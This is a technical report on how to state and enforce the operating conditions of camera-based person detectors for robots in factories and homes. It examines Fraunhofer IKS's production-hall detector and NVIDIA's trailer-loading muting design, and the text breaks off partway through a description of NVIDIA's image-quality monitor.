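# Bounding the operating domain of person detection in factories and homes

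## What an operating domain is and what can be controlled in factories and homes

A person detector is a program that takes in sensor data, usually camera images or the distance readings of a laser scanner, and reports whether people appear in it and where. Engineers train it on many images in which someone has drawn a box around every person, instead of writing rules for what a person looks like. Training adjusts the program's internal numbers until its boxes roughly match the drawn ones. Given a new image, the trained detector outputs boxes, each with a confidence score. A robot that moves among people ignores any box that scores below a threshold its engineers have chosen, and can use the remaining boxes to slow down, steer round someone or stop.

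The most important error for safety is a miss, or false negative, in which the detector fails to detect a person who is present. A false alarm usually only makes the robot stop unnecessarily. How often a detector misses people depends heavily on its surroundings, and factories and homes differ in how much of those surroundings people can control.

### Why a test result holds only for conditions like those tested

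Engineers test a detector on labelled images that they kept out of training. One common score is recall, the share of people in the images that the detector finds. Recall can be much lower on other images.

In *Auditing Quality Filters for Long-Tail Human Data Curation*, Agarwal, Sekar and Vemula (2026) measured such a drop. They work at Gritt Robotics, whose robots move among crews on solar construction sites. They further trained YOLO11s, an off-the-shelf detector, on 200 photographs from a public construction collection. It found 87.5% of the people in 50 other photographs from that collection, but 54.6% of the standing figures in computer-rendered construction scenes. Recall fell by about another 17 percentage points when they put the same figures into poses taken from real site images, including kneeling and bending.

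Two hundred photographs is very little training data, and renderings differ from photographs, so these miss rates should not be taken as those of a commercial product. The comparisons within the simulation are stronger evidence because the team changed one thing at a time. A kneeling person fills fewer pixels than a standing one, which might have explained the whole gap, so the team shrank the standing figures to match. Among 130 figures with little crowding around them, this narrowed the gap from 29 points to 18. Swapping one set of digital humans for another, all upright and in the same places and light, moved recall by 17 points, as much as the change of pose did, which makes it harder to list the conditions under which a detector works.

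Posture also strongly affects detection in real recordings. In *TriSAR-3D and PaintFusion*, Kramer, Wachenfeld and von Stryk (2026) built a detector for rescue robots that combines a laser scanner, a colour camera and a thermal camera. Its average precision, a score out of 100 that rewards finding people and penalises false alarms, was 68.0 for walking people and 18.4 for lying people. When they removed lying people from the training data, every detector they tried scored nearly zero on them. The scoring counts only people between 5 and 30 metres away and leaves out anyone mostly hidden by a closer person. That is sensible for a search team, but people in a living room are almost always within 5 metres of the robot, so the scores cover almost no one there.

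Furniture makes detection worse by hiding parts of the body. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025), a study of pedestrian detectors trained on street scenes, found that hiding any joint raises the miss rate, and that hiding the lower body raises it most. A kitchen counter would hide the lower body much as a parked car does in the street.

Collecting more images does not necessarily fix this, because people who are hard to detect are also hard to label. In the Gritt team's collection, kneeling and deeply bent workers made up 84 of the 3,762 retained examples. An automatic filter had removed examples with uncertain joint positions, and four separate checks all suggested that it removed kneeling and bending workers more often than others.

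An out-of-distribution input is sensor data unlike the training data. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger et al., 2025) describes a simple way to recognise one, which is to measure a property such as brightness in every training image, count how often each value occurs, and compare each new image with those counts. Brightness is easy to compute, but there is no equally simple measure for "a child under a blanket".

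### Where the operating domain comes from

An operating domain is the stated set of conditions that engineers designed a system to work in. The standards call it the operational design domain, or ODD.

The idea of an operating domain comes from automated driving. SAE International's *J3016* (2021), a glossary by the vehicle engineers' association, defines the domain by limits such as environment, geography and time of day. One of its examples is a driverless vehicle that runs only inside a particular military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles an hour. SAE first issued the glossary in January 2014 and published a revision, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, in September 2016. That month NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, asked makers to document the road types, area, speeds and weather for which they had designed each automated system, and to put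 a plain summary in the owner's manual.

*Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025), a proposal for farm machines, describes a later format from the car industry that sorts such conditions into scenery, environment and dynamic objects. In a warehouse, the scenery would be the aisles and floor, the environment would be the lamps and dust, and the dynamic objects would be the people and forklifts.

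Narrowing the domain buys automation. Fraunhofer's *Autonomous Systems on a Leash* gives driverless subway trains and robots in safety cages as systems that already run with little human help, because their operators have closed off the surroundings. In open surroundings, such as public roads, it expects lower levels of automation, or very slow machines. (The institute has also written out a domain for a production hall, the subject of the next section.)

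Aviation also uses the idea, but the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), whose definitions Torens and colleagues quote, defines an "operational domain" for the whole system and a separate "operational design domain" for the learned component. EASA's 2024 *Concept Paper* separates them because a description that suits the whole aircraft lacks the detail engineers need to choose training data. The component's domain therefore refines the system's. It has to state the range of each parameter, how values are distributed within that range, and how the limits on one parameter depend on another.

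A warehouse robot and its person detector need different descriptions of their operating domains. For the whole robot, "indoors, during shifts, adult staff only" may be enough. The detector receives pixels, so its domain has to specify image brightness, distance to the person, camera height and how much of a body may be out of view. These limits also interact, since a dark jacket that is easy to see under full light may not be visible with half the lamps off. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), a survey of ways to check learned components in use, warns that limits set for the whole system do not always match those that matter to the learned component. For example, low sun through an open loading door is within the robot's limits, but the detector may never have received such an image.

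How to write the detector's domain is still unsettled. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), a paper from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), notes that EASA requires both descriptions but gives developers no further guidance on producing them. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, add that any written domain only approximates real conditions, and that some interactions between parameters are almost impossible to define in advance. A more basic difficulty, raised in the monitoring survey, is that in most cases engineers turn to machine learning because they cannot fully specify the task. In person detection, for example, they cannot list every way a person can look to a camera.

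### Enforced, monitored and assumed conditions

Writing a condition down does not make it true. Someone can hold it in one of three ways.

An enforced condition stays true because of physical means or rules, such as a fence, fixed lamps, or an order to wear high-visibility vests. A monitored condition may fail, but a sensor or program checks it while the robot runs. An assumed condition is written down but neither enforced nor monitored, so it can fail undetected.

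Monitoring needs two further parts, a monitor and a fallback. The monitor is a separate program or sensor that checks whether the detector can currently be trusted. The fallback is what the robot does when the detector can't be trusted, such as stopping or relying on conventional safety sensors instead. For cars, SAE calls the goal of a fallback a minimal risk condition, meaning a stable, stopped state. NHTSA asked that a vehicle move to this state when it is outside its domain.

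A domain exit is any moment when actual conditions fall outside the operating domain, whether or not the system detects it. SAE J3016 uses the term more leniently, so a brief change, such as a short stretch of obscured lane markings, need not count as an exit, and the driving system determines when conditions call for a fallback. That is workable on a motorway, where a map or the vehicle ahead can guide the car for a few seconds. When a person is in front of a robot, the main danger is an undetected exit, because it triggers no fallback.

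### Limits held by rules: two mobile robot manuals

Manuals for industrial mobile robots show what enforcement looks like in practice. For their safety stop, these robots use laser scanners rather than a learned person detector. The scanners measure distance and react the same way to a person as to a pillar. Even so, the manufacturers give buyers a long list of conditions to maintain.

The MiR1200 Pallet Jack, from the Danish company Mobile Industrial Robots (MiR), is a self-driving pallet truck. MiR's *Product presentation* restricts it to industrial sites that keep the public out. According to MiR's *Field switching and Personnel detection*, scanners monitor a protective field around the truck that grows as the truck speeds up. If anything wider than about 70 millimetres enters the field, the truck stops and stays stopped until the field has been clear for two seconds.

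On the same page, MiR warns that the protective fields do not account for people's feet, so the truck may drive over them. The site must therefore tell all personnel about the fields and instruct them to wear safety shoes. MiR's *General safety precautions* set further rules for the site. Nobody may place a ladder in the work area, because the truck may drive into it with someone on top. The truck cannot reliably detect glass walls or descending stairs, so the site has to block them off, with bollards for example. MiR tells buyers not to rely on "forbidden zones", areas marked off on the robot's map, because a localisation error or a blocked wheel can cause the truck to enter them. In its specification for the truck, MiR (2025) also asks for a clean, dry floor and even, steady lighting, since strong light from one side can make the robot detect obstacles that do not exist.

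Omron's *Mobile Robot LD Safety Guide* (2019) makes safety depend even more on people. Everyone who works with or near the robots must have attended an Omron training course, and only trained personnel should be in the vicinity. Omron recommends steel-toe shoes. When the robot turns on the spot, an obstacle in its path of rotation does not trigger an emergency stop, so personnel have to stand clear. Omron rates the hazards of being near the robot as minimal but adds that they "significantly rely on the awareness and training of the personnel".

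Both companies also distinguish intended use, which is what they designed the machine for, from what safety engineers call foreseeable misuse, which is any departure from intended use that they can expect. MiR's *Foreseeable misuse* covers use by untrained staff, use outside the areas prepared for the robot, and use near uninstructed bystanders. Omron excludes residential installations. It also excludes areas open to the public unless the buyer first carries out a risk analysis and perhaps adds safeguards. MiR also tells buyers to keep the truck out of residential environments, but its stated reason is interference with radio reception.

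BSI's *Robotics safety requirements industrial robot applications and robot cells*, which covers industrial robots more widely, similarly excludes household consumer products and service robots that the public can access. Personal care robots for the home fall under a different standard, ISO 13482.

### Factory and home, condition by condition

The table lists the conditions that most affect a person detector and the greatest control that an ordinary factory or household could realistically have over each. The home entries are judgements about how households run.

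| Condition | Factory or warehouse | Home |
|---|---|---|
| Lighting | Enforced: fixed lamps and covered windows can give the steady light MiR asks for | Monitored: a camera can measure brightness, but residents draw curtains and switch lamps as they like |
| Clothing | Enforced by rule: safety shoes, vests | Assumed: bare feet, towels, blankets, fancy dress |
| Who is admitted | Enforced: gates, badges, escorts for visitors | Monitored in part: a sensor can register that the door opened, but not reliably who came in |
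| Body size | Enforced through admission: adults only | Assumed: anyone from a newborn to a tall adult |
| Posture | Mostly assumed: rules can ban ladders, but people kneel, bend and fall | Assumed: people crawl, sleep on the floor, hide under tables |
| Animals | Enforced, apart from the odd bird or rat | Assumed, unless residents shut the pet in another room |
| Other moving things | Enforced in part: traffic rules and fleet software for forklifts and robots | Assumed: toys, swinging doors, a robot vacuum cleaner |
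| Layout | Enforced: marked lanes, barriers, prepared areas | Monitored: the robot can compare the room with its map, but clutter moves daily |
| Training of those present | Enforced: courses and supervision | Assumed: an adult may read the manual, a guest will not |

Posture is hard to control in both factories and homes. A factory can decide who comes in and what they wear, but it cannot stop a worker from crouching behind a pallet or collapsing in an aisle, and the detectors above did worst on those poses.

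Much of the factory's advantage comes from controlling who enters. Excluding children limits body sizes to the adult range. The factory can also enforce rules on shoes and training, because everyone inside is an employee or an escorted visitor who can lose access for ignoring them. Homes also restrict entry, but they admit children, such as visiting grandchildren. Households can still control some conditions by closing a door or fitting a stair gate, and a maker can put a lamp on the robot.

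Monitoring is particularly weak for the rows about people, because a check that runs on the detector's own output fails when the detector misses someone. For example, a program could estimate the height of everyone the detector finds and raise an alarm at a small child, but if the detector misses the child, there is no height to estimate. A useful monitor therefore needs another source of information.

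Factories rely on the shoe rule, but nobody can instruct a toddler to wear safety shoes or to stand back while the robot turns. A small child's shin may be narrower than the 70 millimetres at which MiR's scanners react. Omron designed its robots to detect objects at least 190 millimetres tall, and a baby lying on a rug can be lower than that. By MiR's list, a toddler is an uninstructed bystander, so a site that lets the truck run near one has committed foreseeable misuse. The maker of a home robot cannot classify this as misuse, because operating around toddlers is part of a family robot's intended use.

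The comparison is a little unfair to home robots, which can be lighter than a loaded pallet truck. Omron notes that heavier payloads cause more severe injuries. A maker who builds a light, slow robot can accept some contact with people and rely less on the detector.

### Performance levels, and what they leave out

Industrial safety has its own measure of how much trust a protective function deserves. ISO 13849-1, the standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, grades each function from a to e by how rarely it fails dangerously. The grade is the performance level. The limits are averages per hour of operation:

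| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | At most about one in |
|---|---|---|
| b | from 3 × 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 hours |
| c | from 10⁻⁶ to below 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 333,000 hours |
| d | from 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ | 1,000,000 hours |

Omron calculates 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures an hour for laser object detection on its smaller models, which is performance level d. The rate is 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ (level c) for the circuit that shuts off the charging contacts and 3.4 × 10⁻⁸ (level e) for the emergency stop button.

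These figures count faults, such as a broken wire or a stuck relay. They exclude cases where every part works as intended but the system fails to detect a person, such as when a foot lies below the laser beam or a learned detector misses a kneeling worker. A performance level for the hardware therefore does not bound the rate of misses.

A rough calculation shows the size of the gap. Suppose people step into a robot's path ten times an hour, and the detector alone has to stop the robot as reliably as level d requires. It must then miss fewer than one approach in ten million. The detector gets many images a second, so it can miss a person in one image and still detect the approach. But successive images of a motionless, kneeling person are nearly identical, so a detector that misses the person in one tends to miss them in the next. Showing a miss rate that low with 95% confidence takes about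 thirty million approaches without a miss. Only approaches under the conditions of use count towards that total, so tests with adults in work boots would not show how reliably the system detects a toddler.

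## A production hall with a written operating domain: Fraunhofer's person detector

The Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems (IKS), near Munich, is developing a camera system that stops a robot arm when a person comes near it. In *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues (2026) explain how they wrote an operating domain for the system and tested a detector within it. The detector missed a quarter of the people in their test images.

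Trained workers walk freely around an indoor production hall, sometimes carrying toolboxes, while driverless carts (automated guided vehicles) bring goods. The robot arm is fixed in place. It must stop for people but keep working when a cart passes, because the team does not count a collision between arm and cart as a safety hazard. The team uses a learned detector mainly because a light barrier, which stops a machine when anything interrupts its beams, would also stop the arm for carts.

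Fraunhofer IKS's *PROTECT* describes a laboratory prototype of this hall, which the institute built with a sister institute for production technology. Three ceiling cameras film the arm from different angles and record colour and depth, the distance to each point in the image. The floor around the arm is divided into three zones. The arm runs at full speed when a person is in zone 1, slows when the system detects someone in zone 2, and stops when it detects someone in zone 3. If the detector misses a worker, its output is the same as for an empty hall, so the arm keeps its speed.

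### How the team wrote the domain

A person detector has no complete specification, so Kurzidem and colleagues use the operating domain as a partial substitute. They film the situations that each entry in the domain covers, and add entries when they find that the detector is sensitive to something they had left out.

For the layout they borrowed PAS 1883, a British specification for automated driving, and filled it in with industrial standards:

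| Part of the domain | What it covers in the hall | Standards the team used |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Dust and other particles, light level, air temperature | DIN EN 60721-1 and DIN EN 60654-1, on environmental and climatic conditions |
| Dynamic elements | People, vehicles, and things that people carry or move | DIN EN ISO 7250-1 for body measurements, ISO/TS 15066 for human movement near robots |
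| Scenery | Layout of the hall, background, structures that hide people or cast shadows | None named |

Each entry has the same five fields. In the team's published sample, the attribute is "dynamic element", the aspect is a human person and the category is speed of movement. The limits are 1,600 millimetres per second for walking, 2,000 millimetres per second for arms and legs, and 2,000 millimetres per second squared for acceleration. The last field records an assumption, which in this sample is that the limits apply to all personnel whom the safety function covers.

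These speeds matter because they determine how far a person can travel before the arm has stopped. But nothing in the hall prevents workers from moving faster than 1,600 millimetres a second. A worker who jogs at 3,000 millimetres a second to answer an alarm is outside the operating domain, and no part of the system described in the white paper would detect this, although depth cameras could in principle measure speed. The limit is also lower than the one in ISO 13855, a standard on how fast people approach machines. That standard allows for people moving at up to 2,000 millimetres a second in any direction, as Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026) note in *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*.

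The Fraunhofer team does not sort its limits into enforced and assumed ones, but its description mostly shows which are which. The hall's operator enforces admission, training and the ordinary workplace safety rules. The roof keeps out rain, and the arm stays where the installers bolted it. Light can also be enforced if the lamps are fixed and no daylight gets in. Walking speed is assumed, and so are body measurements, since nobody measures workers as they enter. The team also assumes that the carts stop for people automatically and that other measures deal with vibration and electromagnetic interference. It describes no monitored conditions because its study excludes checks after installation.

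Some of the hardest images in the team's tests show situations inside this domain, such as workers tying their shoes or carrying boxes. The detector can miss such a worker while conditions stay within the domain, so even a perfect check on lamps, badges and walking speeds would not reveal the miss.

### Drafting a domain description with language models

Writing these entries by hand is slow, and every hall needs its own set. No standard description exists for industrial sites, because their layouts and tasks differ too much. Fraunhofer IKS's *How to ensure safe operating conditions around robots?* presents the ODD Agent, a tool that drafts the description from photographs, documents and a user's notes.

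The tool uses several programs built on large AI models. Some extract what is visible in the camera views, such as the floor surface, the lighting and places where people could be hidden. Others search uploaded standards and manuals for facts that photographs can't show, such as response times or calibration requirements. A coordinating program merges the answers into a fixed template, prioritizes some sources over others, and flags empty or uncertain fields. A safety expert then reviews the draft, asking questions and making corrections in ordinary language.

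The tool's most useful feature is that it records the source of every field. In one of the institute's examples, a user fills an empty field by typing that there is no sunlight because the area is indoors, and the tool marks the entry as user-provided. Many indoor halls have skylights, and a reviewer can see from the label that this limit is based on a user's statement. The limit remains an assumption until someone covers the windows or installs a light sensor.

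Fraunhofer IKS gives no figures for how often the drafts are right. The drafts can also omit situations that the photographs don't show, such as a person crouching in an aisle. Christensen and colleagues construct the domain mathematically from recorded samples instead of using free text, but recordings can also miss rare situations. For road vehicles, *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (2026) proposes using similar models while the vehicle is moving, to recognise from its cameras whether current conditions are inside the domain. That would turn some assumed conditions into monitored ones, which a drafting tool cannot do.

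### From a quarter missed to nine frames

The top safety requirement for the hall is that a forceful collision between the arm and a worker must be improbable. Kurzidem and colleagues derived from this a requirement for the detector alone, which is that its rate of misses within the operating domain must be sufficiently low. They took "sufficiently low" to mean performance level b, which is fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour. This is a modest target, since level d, whose limit is ten times stricter, is common for applications in which people and robots work together, according to Thumm and colleagues.

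The test set has 2,520 frames, in which the team marked people 7,532 times. The detector missed 1,897 of these, a miss rate of about 0.25. The team had looked for situations in which ordinary detectors fail, including workers who were completely covered, so the rate during a normal shift should be lower. The white paper does not report results for easy and hard frames separately, so we don't know how much lower.

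The authors acknowledge that a miss rate of 0.25 is far above the target, and they propose combining frames over time. If the arm stops whenever the detector finds the person in at least one of n consecutive frames, the system fails only when the detector misses the person in all n. If it misses the person in each frame with probability 0.2518, independently of the other frames, the probability of missing in all n is 0.2518ⁿ. The authors set this below 10⁻⁵ and solve for n. Eight frames give 1.6 × 10⁻⁵, which is too high, and nine give 4.1 × 10⁻⁶. They conclude that nine frames satisfy the requirement, provided that the frames are statistically independent.

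Even if the frames are independent, the conclusion does not follow, because 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ is a probability per group of nine frames and the limit is a number of failures per hour. Converting one to the other requires knowing how many groups an hour contains, or how often people appear. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023), a study of driverless freight trains, makes this conversion by multiplying the chance of a miss by the frequency of obstacles or degraded data, which it sets at two in 24 hours.

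The white paper gives no frame rate and no count of how often workers approach the arm. This report's calculations below assume 30 frames a second and keep the white paper's assumption of independence.

| Assumed situation | Complete misses an hour with nine frames | Frames needed to get below 10⁻⁵ an hour |
|---|---|---|
| A person always in view, frames split into separate groups | 0.05 | 15 |
| A person always in view, counting every run of misses wherever it starts | 0.33 | 17 |
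| A person in view for 2.3 minutes an hour, separate groups | 0.002 | 13 |
| Ten approaches an hour, one group of frames for each | 0.00004 | 11 |

In the top row, an hour at 30 frames a second contains 108,000 frames, or 12,000 groups of nine. Multiplying 12,000 by 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ gives about 0.05 complete misses an hour, or one every 20 hours, which is nearly 5,000 times the limit. With groups of 15, there are 7,200 groups an hour, each with about a 10⁻⁹ chance of a complete miss, and the expected number of complete misses falls to 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ an hour. The 2.3 minutes in the third row is how long a person spends in the robot's workspace under the test conditions of Thumm and colleagues.

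Nine frames would be enough if workers approached the arm no more than about twice an hour and each approach involved only one group of nine frames. The calculation is also pessimistic in one respect, because failing to detect a worker for a third of a second does no harm while the worker is out of the arm's reach.

Going from nine frames to 15 would correct the error in units and add only a fifth of a second. Fifteen frames last half a second, in which a worker at the domain's walking speed covers 0.8 metres, and the zones around the arm would have to be large enough to allow for that.

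The rule stops the arm on any single detection, so one false alarm is enough to stop it. If the detector mistook a cart for a person in one frame in a thousand, a cart parked beside the arm could cause up to 108 stops an hour. The design was meant to let the arm keep working around carts, but the white paper does not report the number of false alarms, so readers cannot tell whether the arm could do so under this rule.

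### Causes that outlast any number of frames

The larger problem is that misses may not be independent across frames, and adding frames does not solve it. A miss rate of 0.25 could come from a detector that misses each person at random in one frame out of four, or from one that finds three quarters of the people in every frame and never finds the rest. Combining nine frames almost eliminates misses for the first detector but does not reduce them for the second.

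Suppose a worker carries a large box past the arm, and the box hides most of the worker's body from a camera. Crossing three metres at walking speed takes nearly two seconds, or about 56 frames. Because the box is there in every frame, the worker may cross the whole area undetected by that camera, even though the chance of missing the worker in all 56 would be negligible if misses were independent.

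*Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) models persistent failures by giving each object a hidden state, "detectable" or "not detectable", and setting the chance of detecting a "not detectable" object to zero. If a share h of approaches in the hall is undetectable from start to finish, the miss rate per approach cannot fall below h, however many frames the system combines. With ten approaches an hour, h would have to stay below one in a million to meet the limit for level b. If one approach in a thousand involved a badly placed box, the detector would miss a worker about once every 100 hours.

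Research on automated driving treats this as a standard difficulty. *The missing link* (2021), on safety arguments for vehicle perception, requires engineers to state, for each cause separately, how errors in single frames combine into a dangerous sequence. Errors caused by rain may be independent from one frame to the next, but errors caused by the reflective surface of an oncoming car recur in every frame. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020), which deals with overestimated distances, argues that unless there are strong arguments for independence, engineers should show that the vehicle is safe even if an error in one frame makes the same error more likely in the next.

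*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) reports simulations in which a car followed another vehicle while its perception failed at varying rates and for varying lengths of time. Raising the detection rate reduced collisions only until the rate reached about 75%. The length of the gaps in detection had a much larger effect. The Fraunhofer detector's rate is also about 75%, but following a vehicle is a very different task, so the match does not establish a threshold for robot arms.

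A better test would count whole approaches rather than single frames. Taiwo and Ekechi (2026), in *Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking*, come close to this, using simulated robots and public video of pedestrians. They count a dangerous event as missed only if the robot never stops during it, and they calculate their error margins from ten-second blocks of video because neighbouring frames are so alike. At 30 frames a second, the 2,520 frames of the Fraunhofer test would last 84 seconds. Even if they come from many separate recordings, they provide little evidence about events that must happen less than once in 100,000 hours.

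Taiwo and Ekechi also give a reason to be careful with ceiling cameras. Their off-the-shelf detector found 43% of pedestrians in one elevated view, 26% in another, and 9% in a quick trial on six frames from almost directly overhead. Pedestrians in these street recordings are small and often crowded together, so the detector should do better in a hall where the cameras are closer to the workers, but those cameras also look down at a steep angle.

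Thumm and colleagues study a different camera system, which predicts how the joints of a person near a robot will move. They show with 99.999% confidence that it has at most 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures an hour. This bound holds for their own test distribution and is necessary but not sufficient for level d. They also assume that exactly one person is present throughout, and leave people entering and leaving to future work. Their guarantee therefore doesn't cover whether the system detects a worker who has just walked in, which is the most important question in the Fraunhofer hall.

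### What the detector missed

Kurzidem and colleagues state that independence amounts to having no systematic errors, but they then show examples of such errors. The dangerous situations they found fall into three groups.

- Occlusion: something hides part or all of a person from a camera, often a box that the person is carrying.
- Unusual pose: someone crouches, lies on the floor or bends down to tie a shoe, while most training images show people standing or walking.
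- Unexpected appearance: a fire protection suit or an unfamiliar uniform changes a person's outline and colours.

All three can last for many seconds. Trained adults produce them during normal work, even with every lamp working and everyone else kept out of the hall. Safety rules can make detection harder, because a suit that protects a worker from fire may also prevent the system from detecting that worker.

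The three cameras help mainly with occlusion. The team chose several views because a box that hides a worker from one side may leave the worker visible from another. The extra views help less when something about the person causes the miss, such as a fire suit that looks unfamiliar from every angle. The white paper reports no miss rate for the three cameras combined. If their errors were independent, the combined rate would be about 0.016 at any one moment, but this estimate relies on the same doubtful assumption as the one for nine frames.

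Another remedy is to train on more varied images. Fraunhofer IKS's *Dependable Person Detection* describes one more, a learned monitor that checks for individual body parts. For unusual poses, the team chose a backup that uses no machine learning.

### Motion detection as a backup

The backup detects movement without recognising people. The white paper does not name the exact method, but the usual ones compare each new image with the previous one, or with a stored picture of the empty scene, and mark what has changed. Depth images make this more reliable because a shadow changes the floor's colour but not its distance from the camera. A worker in a fire suit whom the learned detector misses still changes the image by walking through the scene.

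This suits the hall because its operator can list almost everything that moves there. The cameras are fixed, so the background stays still, and the arm's controller records the arm's position. The learned detector also recognises carts, so any movement that belongs to neither the arm nor a cart can be counted as a person. Kurzidem and colleagues do not explain how they combine the two programs, but some such rule is necessary because otherwise every passing cart would stop the arm. The rule can fail when a worker walks close beside a cart, because the two movements can merge.

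The motion detector's other weakness is that it can miss a person who stays still. Such a person causes no change between one image and the next, and a program that keeps updating its picture of the empty scene will gradually come to treat the person as part of the background. The team chose motion detection to handle unusual poses, among which it lists a person lying on the floor. It may well work for a worker bending to tie a shoe, because the hands and back keep moving. But a worker who has collapsed is both in an unusual pose and motionless, so both programs can fail at the same time, for as long as the worker lies there. The white paper reports no test of the motion detector.

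A factory can largely fix this with its own rule that once something unexplained moves into the stop zone, the arm stays stopped until someone outside the zone has checked the zone and pressed a reset button. The collapsed worker had to walk in before falling, and that movement would have stopped the arm.

Neither the backup nor the repair carries over well to a home. Fraunhofer did not design or test the system for homes, so this is an inference from how motion detection works. A household has no short list of moving things. Curtains stir in a draught, a television picture changes many times a second, and a cat may cross the room at any time. Depth images would remove the television's changing picture but not the movement of the curtain or the cat. A crawling baby and a medium-sized dog are similar in size and height, so a rule that ignores the dog's movement risks ignoring the baby's. Treating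 all unexplained movement as a person would be safe, but the robot would then stand still for much of the day, and people who had to press a reset button each time the cat stopped it would soon do so without looking.

Motionless people are also more common in homes. They sleep on sofas and under blankets, and a baby may lie quietly on a rug for half an hour. Often they were there before the robot was switched on, so it has no record of them moving. A mobile robot's camera moves with it, which changes the whole image. To detect people's movement, the robot would have to subtract its own motion or rely on cameras fixed to the walls.

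### The light barriers stay

Fraunhofer IKS's *Safety Net* describes the prototype as an assistance system that supplements conventional measures such as light barriers, so it does not yet have to protect anyone by itself. This limited role is appropriate because the prototype has a miss rate of 0.25 on hard images and the team's own examples violate its independence condition. A light barrier still stops the arm for a worker in a fire suit or behind a box.

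The institute has kept adding to the design. Fraunhofer IKS's *Person and Object Detection* describes a version that combines whole-person and body-part detection with depth, motion and a check for out-of-distribution inputs, and it describes certification as a future step. At the end of 2025 the researchers discussed the prototype in Augsburg with machine builders, robotics and sensor companies, and TÜV, the German inspection and certification bodies. In November 2026 Fraunhofer IKS (2026) announced person detection for more flexible robots as an exhibit at the SPS automation fair in Nuremberg.

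Keeping the barriers limits what a factory gains from the detector. If a barrier covers the same approach as the cameras, the arm still stops for every cart that crosses the beams, even if the detector can tell it from a person. To avoid these stops, the factory would have to switch the barrier off whenever the detector reports a cart and no person. A worker hidden behind the cart would then depend on the detector and its motion backup.

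## A loading dock watched by fixed cameras: NVIDIA's trailer-loading design

An autonomous forklift loading a trailer has walls close on both sides and cargo in front. Its onboard safety sensors can mistake these for obstacles, and the forklift then slows drastically or stops. The chip company NVIDIA proposes switching off this onboard protection while the forklift is inside the trailer, provided cameras at the dock detect nobody nearby. Safety engineers call this temporary, automatic switch-off "muting". The Fraunhofer hall would need muting to let carts through its light barriers.

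Trailer loading is the reference use of NVIDIA's Halos Outside-In Safety Blueprint, a software package that other companies can adapt. "Outside-in" means that the sensors are on the building instead of the robot. NVIDIA (2026) presented the blueprint on June 22 as part of Halos for Robotics, a range of computers, software and inspection services. The announcement calls the blueprint open source, but NVIDIA's *Release Notes* say that the published code remains under a proprietary licence. The notes also describe version 1.3 as early access and warn that some features should not be used in production.

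### From a camera image to a mute command

Suppose a worker walks towards a trailer while the forklift is inside it. Fixed cameras film the dock, and a learned detector looks for people and forklifts in the images. A tracking program links the detections of each person or forklift over time. In the camera view, the installer has marked a region of interest covering the floor in front of the trailer and a tripwire, a virtual line across the trailer's entrance. The software reports an event when a person is in the region, and another when a person or forklift crosses the line.

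These events go to a program that merges reports of the same occurrence from different cameras. According to NVIDIA's *SEI Configuration*, the program scores how closely two reports match in time (weighted 0.4), place (0.4) and attributes such as object type (0.2). It merges them if the total reaches 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. It also marks any event more than one second old as stale, so that later decisions use recent information.

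According to NVIDIA's *Integration Guide*, a third program, the Safety Decision Maker, mutes the forklift's protection only if the forklift is in the trailer, the count of people in the trailer is zero and the region is clear. Otherwise it sends the command to unmute. Stepping into the region should therefore trigger that command before the worker reaches the trailer.

The Safety Decision Maker can run on a Functional Safety Island, a section of NVIDIA's IGX Thor processor with its own power supply and clocks. NVIDIA physically separates this section from the part that runs the AI software, so a crash in that software should not corrupt the decision. Detection, tracking and merging all run outside the island, though, and isolating the island does not prevent missed detections. If the detector misses the worker, the island applies its rule correctly but uses a wrong count.

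### A count that can be wrong

The decision rule keeps a count, adding one when a person crosses the tripwire on the way into the trailer and subtracting one when a person crosses it on the way out. NVIDIA's *Robotics Safety* says that the cameras also monitor the trailer interior, but the printed rule uses only the crossings and doesn't directly check whether the trailer is empty.

This makes the entrance the most dangerous place to miss someone. Suppose the system detects the worker in the region and unmutes the forklift's protection. The worker then walks into the trailer behind a pallet, which hides them from the cameras at the tripwire, so the count stays at zero. The region is now clear, the forklift is in the trailer and the count is zero, so the rule mutes the protection with the worker inside. It can stay muted for as long as the worker and forklift are both there.

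Cameras outside the trailer may not correct the error, since a person is much easier to hide than a forklift. NVIDIA's *Interpreting the Report*, a guide to the blueprint's test results, notes that the cameras can lose sight of even the forklift when it is deep in a trailer.

The same guide describes a known fault, "counter-drift", in which the software's internal state gradually stops matching the dock during long runs. The software can then report that protection is muted when it should be on. NVIDIA plans a fix and meanwhile tells testers to restart the software between runs. The longest standard test lasts 20 minutes, far less than a warehouse shift. Restarting at a working dock would also begin a new count that omits anyone already in the trailer.

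In NVIDIA's design, when the detector misses someone, the forklift also loses the protection of its onboard sensors, which an ordinary forklift with a camera-based detector would still have.

A rough calculation shows how rare such misses would have to be. Suppose a dock operates around the clock and a worker enters a trailer with the forklift inside once a day. If the system misses one such entry in 1,000, the forklift works near an unprotected person once every 24,000 hours on average, or about 4 × 10⁻⁵ times per hour. That is four times the limit for performance level b. To stay below the limit for level d, the system could miss no more than about one entry in 42,000. Not every miss would lead to an injury, because the worker may see the forklift and move away, but a trailer leaves little room to do so.

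### What the Safety AI Monitor measures

The blueprint's main check on the cameras is the Safety AI Monitor, a separate program that receives the same video as the detector. NVIDIA's *Safety AI Monitor (SAIM)* describes two modes. In learning mode, the monitor records the normal brightness, contrast, sharpness, level of detail and colour of each camera's picture. In active mode, it compares live images with this reference.

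The monitor looks for several kinds of trouble:

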